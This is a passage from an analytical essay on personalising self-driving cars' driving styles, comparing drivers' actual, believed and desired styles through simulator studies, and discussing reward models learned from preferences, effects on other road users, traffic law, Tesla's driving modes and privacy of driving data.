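A stricter test is whether drivers can recognise their own style. Each driver could watch two personalised cars on the same route, one trained on their own drives and one on those of another person with a similar average speed, and say which drives more like them. Both cars would have had the same kind of training, so drivers could no longer pick out their own just because it drove better overall. If 50 drivers were all guessing, 33 or more would be right less than 2% of the time.

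Drivers can be satisfied with a car without recognising its driving style as their own. In the Porsche study, drivers were happier with a system that had learned their preferred speeds for particular bends, though nobody measured whether it drove like them. Drivers may also recognise their own hard braking and dislike it from the passenger seat. If someone wants a gentler ride than they give others, a car that satisfies them should score lower on similarity than an exact copy of their driving would.

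## Whether people want a car that drives as they do

A driver might usually stay one second behind the vehicle ahead on the motorway but sincerely say, if asked, that she leaves about a second and a half. As a passenger, she might relax only when the gap is two seconds. At 100 km/h, those gaps are 28, 42 and 56 metres.

A driver's *actual style* is how she drives, her *believed style* is how she thinks she drives, and her *desired style* is how she wants a car to drive when she is the passenger. Engineers could fairly call a car personalised if it matched any of these styles, but the car would keep a different distance in each case.

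Much of the research on driving style assumes little difference between how people drive and how they want a self-driving car to drive. Liu and colleagues, for example, write that people who use a self-driving system would expect it to drive very much as they do. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, describe this as the dominant assumption in the literature, though not always a stated one.

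### The argument for imitation

The argument behind the assumption has three premises:

1. People drive the way they like to drive.
2. What they like as drivers, they also like as passengers.
3. A car should drive the way its passenger likes.

It follows that a car should copy its passenger's driving.

Common sense gives some reason to think people want a car that drives as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, mention back-seat driving as a sign that people want whoever is driving to do what they would do. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, add a psychological reason, drawing on a theory that drivers try to stay within personal comfort zones. These zones cover safety margins, smoothness, formal and informal rules, and steady progress, and a car that drove like its owner would stay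 within them.

The first premise is false for anyone who can't drive as they would like, which can happen because of heavy traffic, a late start or age. *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which drivers aged 25 to 35 favoured replays of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster driving of the younger group. A car that copied the older drivers would reproduce a limitation that automation could remove. But the evidence on age is mixed. An overview of driving comfort on Encyclopedia.pub cites another study in which younger drivers rejected their own style the most and preferred a defensive one.

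The second premise doesn't account for the difference between driving and riding. Unlike a driver, a passenger doesn't know what the car is about to do and can't change it. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018) describes an experiment on passing bicycles and scooters. People felt more trust and comfort when the automated car steered out earlier and left more room, even if they didn't do so themselves.

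The third premise ignores everyone outside the car, but as far as the passenger's comfort goes, it seems right.

### Riding with an unlabelled copy of oneself

Basu and colleagues tested the argument by letting people ride in a simulated car that reproduced their own driving. The 15 participants were students, most aged 18 to 24. Each first drove a 15-kilometre course in a simple simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a classroom projection screen. On a later day they came back as passengers and rode through four parts of the course, each in four styles: their own, another participant's, a defensive one and an aggressive one.

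The researchers did not tell participants that one of the styles was their own, and they disguised it by changing the scenery and the order of the manoeuvres. They also smoothed out jitters, because someone in a pilot study had recognised a premature stop caused by the simulator's tight brake.

The participants rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. To compare the styles objectively, Basu and colleagues gave each a defensiveness score. The score averages rescaled measurements such as the gap to the car ahead, how far from a junction the driver starts to brake, and the speed in turns.

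On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. The difference was significant on only two of the four parts of the course: a lane change with a fast car approaching from behind in the next lane, and a left turn at traffic lights. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own on at least one part.

In a simpler lane change, several participants had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and on average, participants chose a more aggressive style than their own. One participant said the car left more room than he or she would have, although it was exactly replaying that person's own driving.

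Participants' preferences matched their beliefs about their driving much better than their actual driving. On each part of the course, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. The defensiveness scores of the believed and preferred styles had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. But 46 to 67% misidentified their own style, and the correlation between believed and actual defensiveness was only 0.40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive.

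This conclusion goes a little further than the data. Participants rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so some may have liked a ride first and then rated it as similar to their own driving. That would produce a high correlation even if people's beliefs about their driving had no influence on what they liked. They also recognised their own style better than chance, since guessing among four styles would be wrong 75% of the time. The main statistical test treats about 60 choices as independent, although they come from only 15 people, so the preference for caution is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

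### Cautious cars in better simulators

Later experiments with more people and better equipment also found a preference for caution. Haselberger and colleagues recruited 42 people in Germany for a simulator with a moving platform, but ten dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 32. They first steered along a five-kilometre country road with more than 30 bends and four oncoming lorries, while a computer controlled the speed and the researchers secretly recorded their steering.

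The participants then rode along the same road in four styles, in dry weather and in rain. A "passive" car cornered gently and moved about 20 centimetres away from oncoming lorries. A "rail" car kept to the middle of its lane, and a "sportive" car cut corners. The researchers took the settings for these three styles from measurements of real drivers. The fourth style replayed the participant's own steering.

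| Average rating | Passive | Rail | Own replay | Sportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (out of 10) | 8.40 | 7.92 | 7.06 | 5.80 |
| Satisfaction (out of 10) | 8.34 | 7.94 | 6.96 | 5.73 |
| Trust in the system (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.89 | 3.55 | 3.04 |

The passive car did significantly better than the replay on all three measures. Opinions of the replay varied more, which fits the researchers' view that some people like a copy of their own driving.

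However, the replay also scored lower than the rail car, which suggests that caution isn't the whole explanation. Half of the participants had never used a driving simulator, and they had only 15 minutes to practise. Their replays probably contained clumsy steering that wouldn't occur in their own cars. A version that kept their habits but removed the clumsy steering might have scored higher.

Many participants reacted to differences that they hardly noticed. Only 47% said afterwards that they had clearly noticed differences between the styles, and 15% that they had clearly noticed different reactions to oncoming traffic. Yet oncoming lorries made people significantly less relaxed in every car except the passive one, which moved aside the most. Participants also had difficulty recognising their own driving. Right after the replay, they classed it as "similar to mine" 48% of the time, about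 twice the rate expected from guessing. At the end of the study, just 18% said they had clearly recognised it.

Peng and colleagues separated comfort from similarity more clearly. Their 24 participants rode through English villages and countryside in a moving simulator. One car replayed a defensive human driver, another replayed an aggressive one, and a neural network drove the third. Participants rated comfort and "naturalness" on separate days about a week apart. The researchers defined natural driving as the style "closest to your own driving".

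The defensive car was the most comfortable overall. The 11 participants who scored highest on a thrill-seeking questionnaire found the aggressive car about as natural as the defensive one, but less comfortable. They apparently recognised some of their own driving in the aggressive car but didn't want to be driven that way. The comfort and naturalness ratings came from separate days, so people were less likely to call a ride natural merely because they had just said they liked it. No participant rode in a car that copied their own driving, so their judgments of which style was closest to their own reflect what they believed about how they drive.

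Delmas and colleagues used written scenes instead of a simulator. They asked 103 French speakers to imagine being in a car that drives itself but may hand control back, in settings such as a quiet motorway in clear weather. For each scene, people stated how fast they would drive and how fast they would want the car to drive, assuming they could not be fined for speeding.

| Scene | Own speed (km/h) | Preferred speed of the car (km/h) |
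|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear | 128.5 | 125.2 |
| Motorway, heavy rain | 107.2 | 103.5 |
| Secondary road, clear | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| Secondary road, heavy rain | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| Town, clear | 48.7 | 45.7 |
| Town, heavy rain | 43.7 | 40.7 |

People wanted the car to go about 3 km/h slower than they said they would drive themselves. This compares desired style with believed style, because nobody measured how the participants actually drive. The result is consistent with Basu and colleagues' finding that the two are close, and the method avoids the risk that people liked a ride first and then decided it matched their own driving. But asking both questions about the same scene may have encouraged similar answers. People also varied a good deal around the average. On a clear, quiet motorway, the difference between the two speeds had a standard deviation of 10 km/h, so some people must have wanted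 a car that drove considerably slower than they would, and others one that drove faster.

### Studies that favour similarity

Other researchers have found that people do prefer a car that drives like them. Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, report that drivers trust and accept a car more when its style matches theirs. According to an earlier conference paper on the study, *Investigating the effects of automated driving styles and driver’s driving styles*, the researchers used a questionnaire to divide 32 participants into aggressive and defensive drivers. Each participant then went through twelve scenarios in either an aggressive or a defensive car.

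A match in this experiment means only that the driver and the car belong to the same broad type. Matched pairs can also get higher average ratings even if aggressive drivers don't prefer an aggressive car. Suppose defensive drivers rate a defensive car 8 and an aggressive one 4, while aggressive drivers rate both 6. Matched pairs then average 7 and mismatched pairs 5, yet a defensive car would suit everybody at least as well as an aggressive one. Haselberger and colleagues found that the car's style affected defensive drivers' ratings more than aggressive drivers' ratings, which gives some reason to suspect a pattern like this.

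*Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner, 2017) offers stronger support for imitation, using a more careful copy of each person's driving. Each participant overtook 25 times in each of three situations. The researchers then looked for one representative manoeuvre per situation and invited the driver back three months later. Repeating the manoeuvre captures habits better than a single drive, and the three-month gap gives people time to forget what they did.

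According to an abstract for a talk with the same title, 35 drivers compared their own style with four typical ones. Many liked their own style, but not all of them and not in every situation. The great majority also liked certain typical styles. If that holds more widely, one well-chosen default could please most passengers without personal data.

The alternatives also matter, since people may prefer their own style to artificial ones but prefer a smooth, cautious car with settings taken from real drivers to their own. According to Delmas and colleagues, participants in the overtaking experiments in *Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016) preferred their own style to artificial ones. The preference was stronger when another car was approaching at 160 km/h in the overtaking lane than when that lane was empty. Basu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their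 participants wanted more caution than they had shown themselves in certain situations, including when a fast car approached from behind. Road context clearly affects what people want, but nobody has found a rule that predicts the direction of the effect.

Trust explains some of the remaining disagreement. Delmas and colleagues asked their participants to rate their trust in automated cars from 1 to 5, and fitted a straight line:

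$$\text{preferred car speed} - \text{own speed} = -9.83 + 2.01 \times \text{trust}$$

The fitted line predicts that people with the least trust prefer a car that drives 7.8 km/h slower than they do, while those with the most trust prefer almost the same speed as their own (0.2 km/h faster). Trust accounts for only 15% of the variation, but the pattern fits the idea that passengers ask for caution partly because they doubt the car. If so, experiments with more trusting participants would be more likely to find a preference for similarity over caution.

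How people drive doesn't seem to determine how much they trust automated cars in general. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) surveyed about 200 people and found no significant correlation between trust in the car and self-reported errors or risk-taking at the wheel. But when the car had a particular style, *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust* (Chen, Huang and Zhang, 2023), a questionnaire study with 204 participants, found that the effect of a careful or aggressive car on trust depended on whether the driver was careful or aggressive.

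Judging by these experiments, imitation is a poor default, though it is the right choice for some people. The experiments don't show that more caution is always better. Pan and colleagues cite a simulator study in which people tended to press the accelerator when the car drove defensively and the brake when it drove aggressively. In most of the experiments, people also weren't offered a style fitted to their own preferences. The Porsche researchers came closest with a system that learned drivers' preferred speeds from pedal presses, and satisfaction rose.

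### What each kind of data teaches a car

Engineers who want to personalise a car have to choose what data to collect, and that choice largely settles which of the three styles the car will learn. For the driver at the start of this section, the results might look like this:

| Data | Style it reflects | Gap the car learns |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of her driving | Actual | 1.0 s |
| Her description of her driving | Believed | 1.5 s |
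| Her choices between clips | Desired, as judged from a screen | About 2.0 s |

Each row depends on further assumptions, for example that she wasn't in a hurry when someone recorded her, or that the clips convey what she would feel in the seat. A style slider like the one in STAGE can fall into either of the last two rows. A passenger who sets it to the middle because she thinks of herself as an average driver is using her believed style. If she tries several settings on the road and keeps the one she likes, she is using her desired style. Shah, Weber and Luedtke note in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* that people who can adjust a car's style settle on stable preferences, but that it remains unclear whether these preferences match how they drive.

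A reward model can therefore fit its labels perfectly and still fail to reproduce a person's driving. Suppose a driver keeps a gap of one second, but when she compares pairs of clips, she always picks the gap closer to two seconds. The reward model learns to predict all her choices, including those the engineers held back for testing. The engineers then fine-tune the base policy, which kept a gap of 1.4 seconds, until it keeps two. The car's gap used to differ from hers by 0.4 seconds, and now it differs by a full second. The training worked if the aim was to please her, but it made the car drive less like her, which neither the cross-entropy loss nor the accuracy on the test labels would show.

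The engineers wouldn't solve this by asking her which clip looks more like her own driving, instead of which she would rather ride in. Most of Basu and colleagues' participants gave the same answer to both questions, and around half of them were wrong about their own style. Her labels would then teach the car to drive the way she thinks she drives. To reproduce her actual style, engineers need recordings of her driving, or answers from other people who have watched her drive.

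This also makes it harder to check a copy by asking drivers whether they recognise it. If only 18% clearly recognise an exact replay of their own steering, a driver may fail to recognise a personalised car even when the copy is good, so any such test should include a true replay for comparison. A driver who likes a car and says it drives like her hasn't shown that the copy is accurate either, so participants' preference for the personalised cars of Dong and colleagues doesn't show that those cars drove as they did.

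### A driver who rejects her own driving

Suppose the same driver rides in a simulator without knowing that the car is replaying her own driving. She finds it pushy and asks for a different style. The researchers then tell her that the driving was hers. Should the car learn her own style or the one she asked for?

Someone who values fidelity would still have the car copy her driving. She might find a copy easier to predict, though that reason is weak when she didn't recognise the copy as hers. A better reason applies to cars that sometimes hand control back. Delmas and colleagues suggest that a car with its owner's style would do so in conditions that suit the owner's abilities. If she normally drives at 100 km/h in heavy rain, taking over at 120 would be needlessly hard. But this is only a reason not to let the car drive much faster or follow much closer than she does. It doesn't favour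 her one-second gap over the two seconds she wants, because a longer gap gives her more time when she takes over.

If the goal is her satisfaction, the two-second gap is the better choice, because she has to ride in the car. She may even believe that it drives like her. Basu and colleagues see this as good news, since people should readily accept a car that drives in the style they prefer. But a carmaker could falsely promise a car that "drives like you", and she would agree. Her satisfaction may also depend on what people tell her. She might have enjoyed the replay if the researchers had told her it was her own driving.

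Another answer is to go by her considered judgement, meaning what she would choose after learning the facts and riding again. She might say that she drives too close and ought to leave more room, or that she was in a hurry on the day of the recording. Either reply is a reason against training the car on that recording. Or she might say that a one-second gap feels fine when her own foot is on the brake and too short when it isn't. In that case she has no mistake to correct, and the car should drive differently from her.

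Considered judgements take time to collect, and Haselberger and colleagues note that self-reports can lean towards socially desirable answers. Even so, the style a driver wants is the best target for a car that carries her as a passenger, and a replay is most useful for prompting her to reconsider that style. If she wants a faithful copy of her own driving for its own sake, she can ask for one, but engineers shouldn't infer that wish from the way she drives.

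### If tastes change with use

Her desired style may change as she gets used to the car. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people who come to trust the technology could become comfortable with more aggressive driving. Based on the line fitted by Delmas and colleagues, if her trust rose from 2 to 4, her preferred speed for the car would go from 5.8 to 1.8 km/h below her own driving speed. But the line compares different people at one time, and nobody has shown that one person's preference changes this way as her trust grows.

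The best long-term evidence so far suggests that what people find uncomfortable stays stable, at least without regular use. In *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026) put 28 people in a simulator twice, a year apart. During automated drives, the participants pressed a lever harder the more uncomfortable they felt. One drive, through a city, was identical both times. In the other, the car closed in on a slower lorry, and the researchers made it brake even later in the second year.

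People who reported more discomfort than others in the first year mostly did so again in the second. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the city drives and 0.82 for the lorry drives. Average discomfort in the city also looked similar in both years. Of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, low initial trust had the strongest link with discomfort. They caution that a year of successful rides in one's own car might still increase comfort.

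If tastes do shift, the comparisons a buyer makes before her first ride will go out of date. The car could start with a long gap and ask her now and then whether she would like a shorter one. Recordings of her driving won't reveal the change, because they show only how she drives herself. They may also become harder to update, since she will produce few new demonstrations if the car does most of the driving.

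New comparisons also have a weakness, because the car's driving may shape the preferences they measure. After a year with a two-second gap, she may pick two-second clips because they look normal, and she might have picked clips with a gap of a second and a half if she had been used to that instead. Her answers would then favor whichever style the engineers chose first. They could check by giving her a different gap for a few weeks before asking again. If her choices change to match the car's gap each time, they can't use her satisfaction to decide which gap to choose.

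## Other road users, the law and responsibility

Passenger satisfaction is a good target for the parts of driving that only the passenger feels. But the car shares the road with people who didn't choose its driving style and give no feedback on it. A reward model trained on the passenger's judgements reflects these people's interests only as far as the passenger considers them.

### A merge that saves six seconds

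Suppose a car is joining a motorway at 90 km/h while traffic in the nearest lane is moving at 108 km/h. The car can pull in 10 metres ahead of an approaching vehicle, or wait six seconds and pull in 55 metres ahead of the next one.

| | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the vehicle behind | 10 m | 55 m |
| Extra wait for the occupant | 0 s | 6 s |
| Time until contact if nobody changes speed | 2 s | 11 s |
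| Braking needed behind, after a one-second reaction | 2.5 m/s² | 0.25 m/s² |

The last row gives the least braking the driver behind needs to avoid contact. Easing off the accelerator is enough when the gap is long, but when it is short, a driver who looks away for two seconds hits the merging car.

Suppose the occupant's score for a merge falls by 0.2 points for every second of waiting and by $w$ points for every m/s² of braking she forces on the driver behind. The short gap requires no wait but forces 2.5 m/s² of braking, so it scores $-2.5w$. The long gap requires a six-second wait and forces 0.25 m/s² of braking, so it scores $-1.2 - 0.25w$. She therefore prefers the short gap if $w$ is below about 0.53. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks the short gap 73% of the time if $w = 0.1$ and 26% of the time if $w = 1$. The reward model learns $w$ from her choices, along with the rest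 of her preferences. More careful labelling won't help the driver behind, because the occupant's answers already reflect what she wants.

The learned $w$ may even be too low for a considerate occupant. A clip filmed through the windscreen doesn't show the car behind, and in the lane-changing study the reward model received only lane averages for the traffic behind. The inverse reinforcement learning study by Huang, Wu and Lv included a feature for braking forced on others, but weighted it according to each driver's own habits.

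Even a selfish occupant has some reason to care about the driver behind, since a rear-end collision would injure her too. But if that driver has to brake hard and nobody crashes, the occupant doesn't feel the braking.

### Do owners have the same freedom as drivers?

People already choose how tightly to merge, and the police rarely stop them for it. A car that only copies its owner's choice puts no more risk on others than the owner would by driving, which is a reason to let the owner choose that style. Forbidding it might not make the road safer, because an owner who finds the car too timid can turn off the self-driving system and drive herself.

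One reply is that a maker repeats the choice across a fleet. Suppose the short-gap merge leads to a crash one time in a million, and an owner makes two such merges a day. She can expect one crash in about 1,400 years, so she may sincerely say that her merging has never hurt anyone. A maker with 100,000 cars driving in this style can expect 73 crashes a year.

The 73 crashes don't show that copying adds risk, because they would have happened anyway if the same 100,000 people would have merged the same way themselves. Copying adds risk if it gives the style to people who wouldn't have dared to drive that way, or if all the cars share a flaw. In every case, somebody can now foresee the crashes and prevent them with one software update, which was never possible with 100,000 separate drivers.

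The other reply is that a machine can be held to a higher standard. The law is lenient with people partly because they misjudge distances, get tired and can't watch their speed all the time. A self-driving car has fewer of these limitations. But it also reacts faster, so a higher standard needn't rule out a one-second following gap. Fast reactions help much less in the merge, because the driver behind has to react.

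### What the law permits

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows ministers to authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. A car drives legally, under the Act, if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act also requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

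A car that faithfully copied a careless owner's driving would therefore fail the standard. So would a car set to exceed the speed limit, since it would commit an infraction whenever the road was clear. But careful drivers can leave different gaps to other vehicles, so the standard allows some variation in style.

How much room the law leaves for a personal driving style depends on the country's other rules. A driver who keeps one second behind the vehicle ahead goes against Britain's Highway Code, which advises a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads. Ignoring the advice isn't an offence in itself, but a court can take it into account. In Germany, drivers travelling above 80 km/h can be fined if their gap in metres is less than a quarter of their speed in km/h. At 100 km/h the limit is 25 metres, or 0.9 seconds, so the driver's one-second gap of about 28 metres would just escape the fine.

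The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving systems in June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its maker must show that it obeys traffic rules. The January draft, as quoted by Connected Automated Driving, used the phrase "competent and careful", nearly the same words as the British Act.

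The rules described in the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* are expected to take effect in January 2027. Countries that apply the rules under a 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a separate agreement without that obligation.

The UN rules also deal with unreasonable disruption of traffic, which is relevant to the merge. According to the document archive GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal in May 2026 revised the draft guidance to clarify that the requirement allows normal interaction, such as using an on-ramp, even if this may technically require something of other road users. A car may therefore make others adjust to it, within reason. Such guidance leaves engineers and approval authorities to decide whether 2.5 m/s² of braking is within reason.

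These standards apply to cars that drive themselves. Most cars with selectable styles only assist a driver, who must supervise them. According to a *Briefing* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, the law treats such systems as assistance even when they control steering and speed together. In Europe they come under UN Regulation No 171. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) point out in *ADAS L2 developments* that systems in which one large network turns sensor data into driving commands may not meet all of the regulation's requirements, so makers need an exemption under EU law. Any style learned by fine-tuning such a network would face the same difficulty.

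The United States has no approval step of this kind. Makers certify their own cars, and Electrek notes that Tesla can release software there without asking a regulator first. The main federal check comes after release, through defect law. This law protects "the public" against unreasonable risk, and so covers people outside the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) starts with a preliminary evaluation. If the problem may be real, it moves on to an engineering analysis, which can end in a recall.

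This process is slow and depends heavily on crash reports. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes NHTSA's investigation of how Tesla's driver assistance performs in glare and fog. The investigation began after four reported crashes and took about a year and a half to reach the second stage. A driving style that only makes other drivers brake hard would produce few such reports.

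### The rolling stop

Many American drivers slow to a walking pace at a stop sign and roll through if nobody is coming. In October 2020 Tesla introduced the same behavior in cars testing its "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software, and later included it in some of the driving profiles owners could select.

Tesla's recall report describes a fairly careful rolling-stop feature. The car could roll through a stop sign only at all-way stops, below 5.6 mph (9 km/h), and where every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. It also had to have good visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, but after meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. The stated reason was that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

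The argument from drivers' freedom therefore failed in a case where it looked quite strong, since the habit was common, owners had chosen it, and the car applied it under stricter conditions than most people do. But no court ruled on the argument, because the recall was voluntary, after pressure from a regulator. A stop sign also gives a regulator an unusually clear rule to enforce, whereas no sign specifies how much room to leave when merging.

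### Styles on sale

Speed limits are as clear as stop signs, yet regulators have treated speeding less consistently. In the United States, Tesla's software offers five modes: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to Just Auto, they range from driving below the speed limit to exceeding it most aggressively. NHTSA said in October 2025 that it had contacted Tesla for information about Mad Max, but the mode was still available in June 2026.

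An owner picks one of these preset modes as she might pick "sport" or "eco", and nothing in the descriptions suggests that the car learns from her judgements. No carmaker appears to have said publicly that it trains a style for each owner with a reward model. The closest industry work is research, such as Li Auto's single aggressive style and the Porsche system that remembers a driver's speed in each bend.

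Tesla offers different controls in Europe. Claims Journal (2026) describes "Contextual Max Speed", which adjusts to the flow of traffic, and "Speed Offset", which lets the driver set a speed above the limit. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's system in April 2026, and about ten other countries have accepted that approval. An Estonian official conceded that speeding was a concern but said Estonia had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility.

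Sweden's Transport Administration wanted Tesla's speed offset removed. In a statement reported by GoAuto (2026), it argued that letting automated systems systematically exceed legal limits could undermine the law and the safety benefits expected of automation. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the function is already illegal.

Tesla has since reduced the maximum offset from 50% to 10%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the change on 3 November. In a 30 km/h zone, a driver can now select at most 33 km/h, down from 45. According to the Romanian article *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa. Ce restricții apar*, the offset also resets to zero every time the car starts, so a driver who wants to speed has to set it again on each trip.

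A cap like this works only if the car knows the speed limit. In July 2026 the Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla Model 3 for about 400 kilometres over three days. The results, published in September in Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), were poor on slow streets:

| Type of street | Places tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
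| 30 km/h, Brussels region | 29 | Exceeded the limit in 16 |
| 20 km/h residential zones | 12 | Exceeded the limit in 5 |
| Cycle streets, 30 km/h | 6 | Showed the correct limit in none |

In the 16 stretches where the car drove too fast, its top speed averaged 44 km/h. On cycle streets, it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, which Belgian law forbids there. It otherwise drove cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

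Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* reports that the car was in Standard mode, with the offset at zero and Contextual Max Speed off, so the testers hadn't chosen speeding as a driving style. The car often read the 30 km/h sign correctly, then displayed a limit of 50 and set its speed by that. If the offset applies to the displayed limit, a driver who selects the permitted 10% could be doing 55 km/h on a 30 km/h street.

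The test covered one car, one software version and a few streets, picked by a group with a clear point of view. It's still good evidence that a car can be polite while breaking the law. A passenger comparing clips might well approve of a car that gives way so readily, without noticing that it is driving 14 km/h too fast.

### Who is responsible

Regulators hold the driver responsible during assisted driving. RDW says so in its explanation of the approval, and a spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds*, said the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible". This is fair to a driver who deliberately selects a speed above the limit but harsher on one whose screen shows a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h street, even though that driver should still read the signs.

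When a car drives itself, the British Act moves much of the responsibility from the person in the driving seat to the company that obtained the authorisation. The person usually can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, and the company must keep the car up to the standard. Under an earlier act, from 2018, the insurer pays an injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The insurer can pay less to an owner who tampered with the software, but choosing a style from the maker's menu isn't tampering, so the company has good reason to keep the menu short.

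An owner who knowingly asks for tight merges bears some of the moral blame if one causes harm, but she is only responsible for what she could foresee. If she picked short gaps in clips of city traffic at 40 km/h and the reward model extended that preference to motorways, she is less responsible for a motorway merge, because she never chose it. Her responsibility is weaker still if the car learned from recordings of her driving, since many people don't recognise their own style when they see it.

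Other evaluators bear even less responsibility. They said which clip they preferred, not how a car should be allowed to drive, and most will never learn how their answers affected the reward model. The maker chose the question, the scenes and the amount of fine-tuning, and could test the result before selling it. It can't blame the evaluators by pointing out that the style came from human feedback.

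### Driving data as a fingerprint

Data good enough to reproduce a person's driving style can also be used to identify that person. Dong and colleagues chose their ten style measures because drivers differed most on them, and someone trying to recognise drivers would choose measures in much the same way. In their simulator, drives by the same person were far more alike than drives by different people. Their software also labels every recording with the driver's identity, which is reasonable for volunteers in an experiment but would be sensitive in a family car.

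Their results don't show how often a computer would identify the right driver, and comparing drivers would be harder on ordinary roads, where people drive different routes. But a household car has only a few likely drivers. An insurer could use style data to work out that the teenager was driving, or an employer could use it to check who took the van.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats information about an identifiable person as personal data. Its definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics if technical processing of them can uniquely identify a person. A style vector could therefore fall under the stricter rules for biometric data when a company uses it to identify drivers. If the company uses the same vector only to set the following distance, those rules probably don't apply.

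Comparisons between clips reveal less about a person than recordings of her driving. Fifty choices may show that she likes a two-second gap, but not where she went last Tuesday or how fast she drove. The fine-tuned policy can also reveal her tastes. Deleting the recordings after training doesn't remove her style from the network's weights, so she would also have to reset the car before selling it.

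### Moral judgements instead of taste

Engineers could also ask people what a car ought to do, rather than what they would enjoy as passengers. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose this for collisions that braking can no longer prevent. A separate policy then takes over and either keeps the car on course or steers it sharply left or right.

The method is close to the one used for driving style, except that evaluators said which of two trajectories was more ethically appropriate. The policy's reward was 70% reward model output and 30% hand-written safety terms. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. They judged the policy against the simple utilitarian rule of choosing the action that injures the fewest pedestrians.

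With human feedback, the policy followed this rule in 42.5% of test scenarios (17 of 40). Without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the evaluators rewarded self-sacrifice over minimising casualties and that the policy learned this preference from them.

The researchers acknowledge that they had only two evaluators, both from a college population. With so few people, a reward model trained on moral judgements represents the public no better than one trained on tastes.

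The interpretation is also doubtful. The policy trained with feedback sometimes swerved right but never left, although swerving left was correct in half of all scenarios. A moral preference for self-sacrifice, or for leaving things as they are, gives no reason to treat left and right differently. A failure in training would explain this at least as well. The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable either, since one is a peak, and 90.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 40.

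Asking people other than the occupant is still worthwhile, though it would be more useful for everyday merges than for rare dilemmas. Engineers could show evaluators the same merge twice, once from the merging car and once from the car behind, and ask whether it was acceptable. They would need many evaluators, including people who mostly walk or cycle, because a panel of motorists would tend to judge from a driver's point of view.

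### Personal choice within common limits

A sensible design sets the same limits for everyone and uses the occupant's reward model only to choose how to drive within them. Constraints and safety filters that can do this already exist in some form. Traffic law similarly sets a maximum speed and lets people drive more slowly.

UN Regulation No 79, on steering equipment, contains a limit of this kind for lane changes that a car carries out after its driver signals. It protects the vehicle approaching from behind in the new lane. The distance to that vehicle must be at least

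$$0.4\,\Delta v + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2 \times 3} + 1 \times v$$

where $v$ is the speed of the car changing lane and $\Delta v$ is how much faster the other vehicle is going, both in metres per second. The formula assumes that the driver behind starts braking after 0.4 seconds, at 3 m/s², and should end up no closer than the distance the car ahead covers in one second.

In the merge at the start of this section, $v$ is 25 and $\Delta v$ is 5, so the minimum is 2 + 4.2 + 25, or about 31 metres. The rule would therefore forbid the 10-metre gap, even if the occupant preferred it. She could still choose between gaps of 35 and 55 metres, and her reward model could learn from that choice.

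Choosing the numbers in such a formula means deciding how much one person may inconvenience another. If the driver behind should never have to brake harder than 1 m/s², the minimum rises to about 40 metres. The merge is then gentler for that driver, but in heavy traffic the occupant and everyone queuing behind her on the ramp may wait longer. Engineers can calculate these effects, but they have no special authority to decide whose time or comfort matters more.

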